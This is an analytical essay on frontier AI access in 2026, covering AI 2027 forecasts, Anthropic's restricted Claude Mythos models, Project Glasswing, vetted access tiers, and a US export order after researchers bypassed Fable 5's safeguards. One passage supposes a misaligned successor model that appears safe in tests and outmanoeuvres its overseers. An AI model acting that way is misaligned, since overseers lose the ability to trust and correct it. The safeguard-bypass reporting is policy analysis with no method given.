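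In *Introducing AI 2027*, a member of the *AI 2027* team predicts that if the AI does what its controllers want, power will by default end up with a few dozen technology magnates and members of the executive branch. He expects this group to be too divided for outright dictatorship, and calls the result "technofeudalism".

The objection has limits. A system that only writes code and finds software flaws could do great damage but could not occupy a capital, so a coup would still need soldiers until robots could replace them. The argument also doesn't show that everyone must have access. If Congress, the courts, several agencies and independent auditors were vetted and given the same model as the President, no small group would have a monopoly, even if the public had no access. This would depend on the people already in control agreeing to share the model and keeping to the agreement when it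 became inconvenient.

### The case for early public access

*Beware delaying public deployment* appeared in mid-2026 on a blog linked to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its author thinks that well-meant delays may be making AI more dangerous, and tentatively recommends against delaying public releases without also slowing development and internal use.

According to this argument, a safety check before public release comes too late, because the crucial step is when a company uses a model internally to design its successor. If the first model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass on those goals or loyalties. By the time the successor is ready for sale, it may be too capable to stop. It could appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, and its usefulness would create strong pressure to release it anyway.

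Delaying public release also does harm. The public and most politicians cannot react to abilities they have never seen, and the owner's advantage over everyone else grows. Outside researchers have only weaker models to study and to use for safety work. Giving selected partners access provides some of the benefits of public release, but the essay's author thinks it misses most of them. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the author would have companies reverse the usual order and release them publicly before using them for that research.

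The obvious objection to openness is misuse. The author accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term, but is unsure about the following one to five years. Biology is a partial exception to the case for openness. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage there than in hacking, but a model can also refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting defenders much. This supports blocking that function and releasing the rest of the model, rather than withholding the whole model.

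A large gap between internal and public models might also help defenders by lengthening the "adaptation buffer" described in AI Frontiers. The essay treats this as a serious possibility and discusses a strategy in which companies never release a frontier model to the public. This would be expensive and require years of discipline. If that discipline failed, everyone would suddenly face a much stronger model without having had the chance to prepare gradually.

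The buffer also works only if defenders have the model. Hospitals are not protected while a company uses it only for its own research. The defenders' argument therefore justifies giving vetted defenders access before the public, but it doesn't justify the company having access before everyone else. Giving the model to selected partners may well be enough for repairing software, but not for helping voters and legislators understand what is coming, which is the strongest reason for wide access.

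The author's biggest worry about early release is that rivals would use the models for their research or distil them, which would speed up AI in general and leave the leader less room to be cautious. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh this risk, but someone who thinks a long lead is the main source of safety could reasonably disagree.

### How the predictions compare with events to the end of 2026

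Restrictions arrived sooner than in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the government is still mainly a customer in 2026, and OpenBrain first holds back a model in January 2027. In reality, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and in April offered it only to selected organisations. The US government then put export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

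Anthropic gave misuse as its reason, whereas Stix and colleagues had emphasised the research advantage. A company protecting its lead might also cite danger, as OpenBrain does, but it would probably not have included rival developers among its first partners, as Anthropic did. The best evidence for the research motive is a smaller restriction that Anthropic had introduced by mid-2026, when it began trying to stop customers from using its models for frontier AI research. That could preserve a lead, but it could also be a sincere attempt to slow a dangerous kind of progress.

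OpenBrain sells the public smaller and weaker models, whereas Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, under the name Fable, with certain functions blocked. This makes the gap between the public and restricted versions easier to see, and easier to close because the developer can relax a filter without training a new model.

Heavy internal use did arrive, and by September 2026 Claude was writing nearly all of Anthropic's new code. But the company did not cut back its sales, though Apollo's forecast suggested it would. Its revenue was about $33bn in the first nine months of the year, nearly as much as the $35bn that *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain for the whole of 2026. Because customers were paying more than *AI 2027* predicted, a company had more to lose by withholding its best models.

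Aschenbrenner's government project had not appeared by the end of 2026, although he had given it until 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories had not merged, and Anthropic listed its shares in November with its founders still in control. The trigger he expected came roughly on time, when Mythos showed alarming hacking ability. He was right that Washington would step in, but so far it has acted more as an unpredictable regulator than as the head of a Manhattan Project. It responded to Mythos by interfering with particular releases, and its export controls kept two Anthropic models offline for less than three weeks.

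In early 2025, some sceptics had reasonable evidence for doubting that companies were using models internally for longer before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Dario Amodei's remarks about Claude 3.5 Sonnet implied a delay of two to nine months, depending on which version he meant. If anything, the delays seemed to be getting shorter. Mythos Preview was still closed to the public four months after Anthropic started using it, but that is within the same range, so the length of the delay alone does not prove the sceptics wrong.

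However, the gap between internal and public models can grow even if the delay before release stays the same. At the old pace of progress, keeping a model inside for six months puts the public six months behind. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI has made overall progress about five times faster by June 2027, so the same delay would put the public about two and a half years behind, measured at the old pace.

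## Claude Mythos Preview: a model offered first to chosen defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any of the company's earlier models. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. A leading company was now keeping its best model from most customers, as Apollo and *AI 2027* had predicted. But most of the first users were civilian firms, whereas Apollo and *AI 2027* had expected the company or the government to keep such a model to itself.

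Anthropic could hardly have kept the model secret by then. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft blog post about it had already leaked through a misconfigured publishing system. The draft warned that models like this one would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

### What the model could do

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit for it. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the publicly described flaws without human guidance.

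Its progress at writing exploits was more striking. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's comparison on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

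The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later reported that in a May retest, a newer version of Mythos Preview captured the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also captured a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

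These networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. That ability would be very useful to a criminal, but it falls well short of one that would decide a conflict between states with competent defenders.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure exploit writing. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it.

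A holder who wanted to win a contest would have kept the flaws Mythos Preview found secret and exploited them. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic could in theory have done this. Anthropic instead reported flaws to the people who could fix them, and each repair destroys a possible attack. It did not give up the offensive value entirely, since it later helped the NSA with offensive work, according to the Financial Times.

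### Why Anthropic held it back

In its announcement, Anthropic said that other developers would soon have similar models and that defenders needed a head start. It wanted to sell models of this class eventually, but first it needed filters that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these filters on a less capable Opus model.

No rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. The system card, the safety report Anthropic publishes with each major model, states that the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Anthropic judged that such risks remained low. The policy would not oblige the company to hold back a similar model next time either.

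Fear of losing control of the model explains little of the decision. Anthropic did, for the first time, review a model's behaviour for 24 hours before giving it to staff, and it rated the danger from misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier models. But staff then used the model widely for six weeks before the announcement. A separate Anthropic risk report describes heavy internal use for coding and generating data.

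A research advantage is harder to rule out. The system card concludes that the model fell short of compressing two years of AI progress into one, the threshold in Anthropic's policy, but the company was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Anthropic's first partners included rival developers such as Google, but they received the model only for defensive security work, such as repairing their own software, and not for AI research. This restriction weakens the partner list as evidence against a research motive.

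### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. The eleven outside founding partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic offered the participants up to $100m of free use. After that they would pay $25 for each million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it generated. The partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

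Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. When it added about 150 organisations on June 2, it estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new partners came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

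This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible while giving few users access, since one repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. It also favours large organisations. A town hospital with its own badly written booking system would not qualify, even though an attack on that system could close the hospital.

### What defenders found and how much they repaired

Within weeks, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Rose reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Mozilla thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite human researchers, but the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

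The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Epoch counted serious flaws at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The model may not account for all of the increase, because Anthropic had just offered $100m of free use and OpenAI was also paying for similar searches. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Epoch thinks the model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter, which saves much human work.

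Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and identified 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. The company and six security firms checked 1,752 of these and found that more than 90% were real, Help Net Security reported. But a real flaw can be less serious than the model's rating. VulnCheck, which tracks software vulnerabilities, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. If the same ratio held for the whole scan, about 3,500 of the 6,202 would count as serious.

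Repairs were much slower. By May 22 Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 1,596 flaws in 281 projects (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), but they had fixed only 97 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, *Project Glasswing*). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found this strange and complained that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a partly innocent reason for withholding those details. By convention, researchers keep a flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a repair, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence in May without helping attackers.

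The totals in October were larger but not much easier to check. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic believed the true effect was at least five times as large, because only some partners had answered its survey. The totals came from 33 reports, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Extrapolating from them to all partners is risky, because the organisations that found the most flaws had the most reason to reply.

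Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches had been released by then. That is about 7% of the number of flaws found, though one patch can fix several flaws and the reports were incomplete. Defenders had not finished repairing their software, so if the only purpose of the restriction was to let them do that first, it should have lasted a good deal longer.

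### A public version after 63 days

Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the general public on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). That was 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview and 105 days after its staff began using that model. A flaw found on the day of the announcement would still have been within its 90-day secrecy period. A US export-control order took Fable 5 offline three days after its release, so the public did not have lasting access until July 1, 85 days after the Mythos Preview announcement.

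Fable 5 was the first public version to share a model with Mythos and pass blocked cyber requests to an older model, in its case Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to replace Mythos Preview, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Releasing Fable 5 was consistent with that statement only because it did not give the public those cyber abilities. Anthropic had no filter precise enough to let a hospital test its own network while stopping a criminal from attacking it, so it blocked both uses and sold access to the model's other abilities.

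The price fell too. Both versions cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. A job that sent 10 million tokens and received 1 million would have cost $375 with Mythos Preview and now cost $150. The cheaper model was presumably also easier to supply to many customers at once. Because better filters and lower running costs arrived together, we can't tell from the release date which one Anthropic had been waiting for.

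In August Anthropic gave more defenders some benefit from the unblocked model. Business customers could run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which reported flaws and suggested repairs but did not let them instruct the model. Security companies could build the model into their own products on similar terms. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. A customer who sees only a finished repair has much less chance to do so.

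### From chosen partners to verified applicants

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given vetted security teams looser safeguards on weaker models. Anthropic had mostly looked for partners before the merger, but security workers could now apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions.

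| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
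| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Firms applying for Red Team Access must provide evidence of their security work and attest that they run background checks on employees. Most users must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse, and the company can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

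Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of the access levels, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated cyber operations five times each. With the ordinary public safeguards, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and 4 succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. Its success rate without safeguards was 67.6%, so a Red Team user gets essentially all of the model's ability on this test.

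Anyone can buy Opus 5.5. Epoch lists Mythos Preview's score on the same benchmark as 29.2% and Mythos 5's as 36.7%. If the tests were comparable, within six months the company was selling the public a filtered model with more than twice the hacking ability of the one it had withheld in April. By then it relied almost entirely on filters to prevent the misuse it had earlier tried to prevent by refusing to sell the model. A user who got round the filters would have a much stronger tool than Mythos Preview, and a criminal who passed the verification would not need to get round them.

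Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, both priced at $8 and $40. Mythos remained limited to applicants Anthropic had verified. Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that each generation of Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, but that Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as its predecessor. Yet Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic rated the model's cyber ability as roughly equal to that of Opus 5.5 on its other tests. "Mythos" was first the name of an unusually dangerous model, but by November it mostly meant the version with fewer blocks.

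### OpenAI's vetted model and the effect of rivalry

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered a cyber model to its own vetted users. By June it also had a cyber version of GPT-5.5. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is similar to Anthropic's. Escape, a security company that joined both in the same month, describes them as solving the same problem.

OpenAI probably did not build all this in response to Mythos, since a week is too short to train a model and set up a vetting scheme. It may have hurried an announcement it was already preparing. Willison had noted on April 7 that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a strong reputation for finding flaws and that stronger models were on the way. Both companies' products were becoming useful to hackers, and both had security customers who complained about blocked requests, so they could easily have reached the same solution separately.

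Unlike Anthropic at first, OpenAI offered a general model alongside the one for vetted users. It then launched GPT-5.5, which finished AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result Mythos Preview had achieved in AISI's first test. Customers who could not get Mythos Preview could soon buy a strong alternative. In June Anthropic adopted the same basic arrangement, with one version for the public and another for vetted users.

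Rivalry therefore probably shortened the wait for the general model, though the only evidence is the order of events. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and it released Fable 5 well before that. It may also have moved sooner because it was preparing to list on the stock market. HaystackID, a legal technology company, notes that the June expansion of Glasswing came one day after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Fable 5 followed a week later, when investors were about to scrutinize Anthropic's sales.

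Competition did much less to widen access to the cyber functions. GPT-5.5 was strong at hacking and its launch caused no catastrophe, but Anthropic kept those functions restricted. Both companies could limit them without losing many ordinary customers, because few people buy a chatbot to break into networks. A decisive capability would be harder to restrict if ordinary customers wanted it, for example to write software or do research.

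### Governments, banks and volunteer maintainers

NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among the foreign institutions that got access in June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). India's CERT-In got access later. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not name the new members. Anthropic also did not publish a list of those it had turned down. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a country waited because its systems mattered less, because its security was poor or because Washington objected.

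American organisations had most of the advantage at the start. The outside founding partners were all American companies except the Linux Foundation, which is also based in the United States. The two-month delay was short compared with the years Britain waited for American nuclear information, but foreign organisations still need American approval for the highest level of access. A European company that tests power grids must now satisfy both Anthropic and the US government before it can use the least restricted version on European infrastructure.

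JPMorganChase was the only bank among the founding partners. According to Rose, an unnamed bank in the programme used Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5m transfer. Banks can also apply for the verification programme, but the Defense Access level suits most of them. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for a higher level.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply for the model through a separate programme. Anthropic also gave $4m to foundations that support them, and in August it added $35m in credits for securing open-source projects. For many maintainers, though, the model mainly meant more work. Even before the announcement, curl's Daniel Stenberg was spending hours a day on security reports written with AI, many of them good. A company such as Google can assign engineers to a list of 500 flaws, while a volunteer with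 a full-time job may take months to work through it.

TNW (2026) notes that a European law requiring companies to report vulnerabilities took effect on September 11, three weeks after Anthropic announced the credits. European projects therefore had more flaws to deal with just as the legal duties around them grew. Money for repairs may help these projects more than access to the model would, because they already receive more reports than they can handle.

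### Was the scarcity marketing?

Some people accused Anthropic of seeking publicity, the same charge OpenAI had faced over GPT-2. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it. He still thought the caution was justified, because even before Mythos appeared, respected maintainers of Linux and curl had begun warning about AI's skill at finding flaws. He was willing to go without the model so that trusted teams could have more time.

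Independent tests by AISI and Epoch support him on the main point. Both found that the model was a clear advance, when they should have found an ordinary one if Anthropic had invented the danger. The charge of exaggeration holds up better against particular numbers. Claude overstated the severity of many flaws, and an early search by VulnCheck found only one entry in the public vulnerability database explicitly credited to Glasswing, though 40 credited Anthropic's researchers. The database fills slowly, so that count reflects how little outsiders could verify more than how little the partners had found.

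Even if the danger was real, warning about it was also good for Anthropic's business. Anthropic in effect told every large company that it needed better security and that Anthropic had the best tool for it. The free use brought the largest technology companies into the programme and got their engineers used to depending on Claude, and it probably cost Anthropic well below the $100m list price.

A more serious complaint is about the partners' market power. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products, and they had the model two months before most of their smaller competitors could hope to get anything similar. When Anthropic created the three levels in October, existing Glasswing members moved to the highest one without a new review for the models they already used, while new applicants for that level must pass the joint review with the US government. The exemption may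 be reasonable, since Anthropic had already vetted the early members, but it preserves their advantage.

The verification programme is some evidence that market power was not the main purpose of the restriction. A company that wanted to keep security tools scarce would not invite individuals with a $20 subscription to apply and aim to answer them in two days. Access widened for defensive work and checks increased for offensive work, roughly as we would expect if the restriction was meant to prevent misuse. But a company that had found a safer way to sell to more people would do the same, and both motives favoured the same decisions for most of 2026. A better test would be a case in which improved filters made a model safe to sell but selling it would help a serious rival.

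Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, defended the limits at a conference in India on December 3. He said the company had to be "extra careful" because abilities that help find and repair flaws also help exploit them, Rediff reported. He called Glasswing an initial effort and the verification programme a better approach, because under it Anthropic tries to answer applicants quickly and weighs the value for defence against the risk of misuse.

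He also supported export controls and other limits when the most advanced technology could help non-democratic countries leap ahead. The aim here is to keep an advantage over rival states. The April announcement had also made this argument, calling for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. A restriction with this purpose would not end when the filters became good enough, because it could exclude even an honest user, such as a Chinese bank.

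Cuéllar said that countries which rely on foreign AI need confidence that nobody will switch off their access. Anthropic can promise not to do so itself, but after June foreign customers knew that the US government could take the models offline despite such a promise.

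## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By midnight no customer anywhere could use either model, so a state had taken a leading AI model away from civilians who were already using it. The government and Anthropic had little trust in each other because they had spent months fighting over the reverse situation, in which Anthropic sold Claude to the public but limited the military's use of it.

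### The dispute over military use

Anthropic put Claude on classified government networks in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic and three other companies contracts worth up to $200m each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The Washington Times (2026) reported that around September 2025 the department began pressing the company to drop these restrictions and permit "all lawful uses".

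The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was therefore mainly about who decides how the military uses Claude, rather than about any planned operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's chief executive "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do", Axios reported. An elected government can reasonably object to a supplier choosing among its lawful operations, but a supplier can also reasonably refuse work it thinks dangerous, and a law written before this technology may permit many uses that Congress never considered.

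On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. The same day, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. This went far beyond cancelling a contract, because taken literally it would have cut Anthropic off from companies such as Google, which supply its computing power and also work for the Pentagon.

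Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the department had relied on two statutes, one of which requires challenges to be filed directly in a federal appeals court in Washington. The two cases have produced conflicting results. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the President's ban and one designation. She called it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to Axios. In August, she permanently struck down that designation and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, but she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

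The Washington court accepted in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but refused to suspend the other designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The court upheld that designation on September 25. The Defense Department can therefore keep Claude off its own systems, but it cannot order its contractors to stop all dealings with Anthropic.

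Civilian customers made it much easier for Anthropic to refuse. Its annualized revenue was $14bn in February, so the Pentagon contract was worth at most 1.4% of a year's revenue. The day after the ban, Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. The Pentagon also had alternatives, and by May 1 it had arranged to use AI from eight other companies on classified systems. If Anthropic had held a decisive capability that nobody else could supply, the government would have had far more reason to force it to comply.

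### How a rule about nationality became a global shutdown

Ten days before the June order, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5, and that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved its release.

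Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). An administration official told Axios that the government first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

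Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

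The order could apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". American export law covers technical information as well as goods. If an engineer in Seattle hands controlled designs to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a US citizen or permanent resident. It meant that Anthropic would need a licence for Fable 5 to answer a French student in Boston, even though the model never left its American servers.

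Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. A company can guess roughly where a user is from their internet connection, but that doesn't show citizenship, and neither does an email address or a bank card. Many requests also came through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in the National Law Review that the restriction could extend to coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents that passed work to the model, if foreign employees used them. Anthropic would have had to trust each business to check its own employees' citizenship, starting that evening, with criminal penalties for mistakes.

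Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it made American customers feel the effects of the order. That is possible, but the legal danger is enough to explain the shutdown. Anthropic couldn't split its product by market, as Netscape had done with encryption, because it didn't know which of its customers counted as foreign.

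The order still allowed Anthropic's American employees to use the models for research and coding while every customer was without access.

### Was the finding serious?

Officials gave several reasons for the order, none of them in a public document at the time. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. There was also a single-source report that a group linked to China had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in the government had raised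 this with it (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

These reasons are compatible, since a foreign spy agency might use such a bypass, but they imply different remedies. Anthropic can repair a filter in two weeks, but the repair won't stop Chinese intelligence from being interested in the model next year.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. The company thought that recalling a commercial model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It conceded that no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass.

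Anthropic later tested its claim on other models, and three of them, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had already signed an open letter supporting its position. Hoefer also mentions a security researcher who saw the original work and considered it defensive research.

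Hoefer distinguishes two standards that a government might apply. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if the model gives an adversary something that other models do not. Anthropic had a good defence under that standard, particularly if a Chinese model could do the same work. Under the second, the government would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same ability, because it cannot recall an ability that has spread. This standard is easier to apply because officials need not track every rival model. It would also cover almost every leading model, yet the government left GPT-5.5 on sale.

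The order makes more sense if officials were worried about what the demonstrated bypass could lead to. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a way through Fable's filters might eventually expose much more than Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic's comparison shows that the known bypass gave away little, but it doesn't rule out a well-funded intelligence service getting further. If that was the worry, officials needed to assess how far the bypass could go, and the government published no such assessment.

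### The less restricted model came back first

Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost every day for two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and institutions regained access. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic had picked its own partners for Mythos Preview in April, but Lutnick, a cabinet member, now decided which of them could use its successor.

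Fable 5 remained blocked for four more days. Lutnick lifted the whole order on June 30, and the public got the model back on July 1.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government was worried about strangers getting through Fable's filters. The organisations with access to Mythos did not need to, since Anthropic had already removed many of the blocks for their work. The safeguard for Mythos was the choice of users, whom the government could check name by name. Many of them also defended critical infrastructure, so restoring their access made the country safer while the argument about Fable went on. The order of return suggests that officials cared more about who was using the model than about how much it could do. A government with a decisive system might well make the same choice and give it to a few trusted firms long before it let the public use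 even a weakened version.

Foreign defenders waited longer than American ones to regain access to Mythos 5. When the order ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about restoring the model to its international partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It no longer needed a licence for this, so the government still influenced access after its formal order ended.

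Anthropic made several changes and promises:

- It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.
- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help them.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
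- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

Anthropic maintained throughout that the finding was harmless, but it accepted a filter that blocks innocent coding and debugging more often. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Anthropic reported that the government's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the new filter may have mattered less to the settlement than the promises of access and cooperation, though neither side has explained what changed Lutnick's mind.

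Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score how serious a bypass is. The score depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The June finding would score low on the first factor if Anthropic's comparisons are right. The companies are in effect proposing the first of Hoefer's standards, which would leave the government fewer occasions to intervene.

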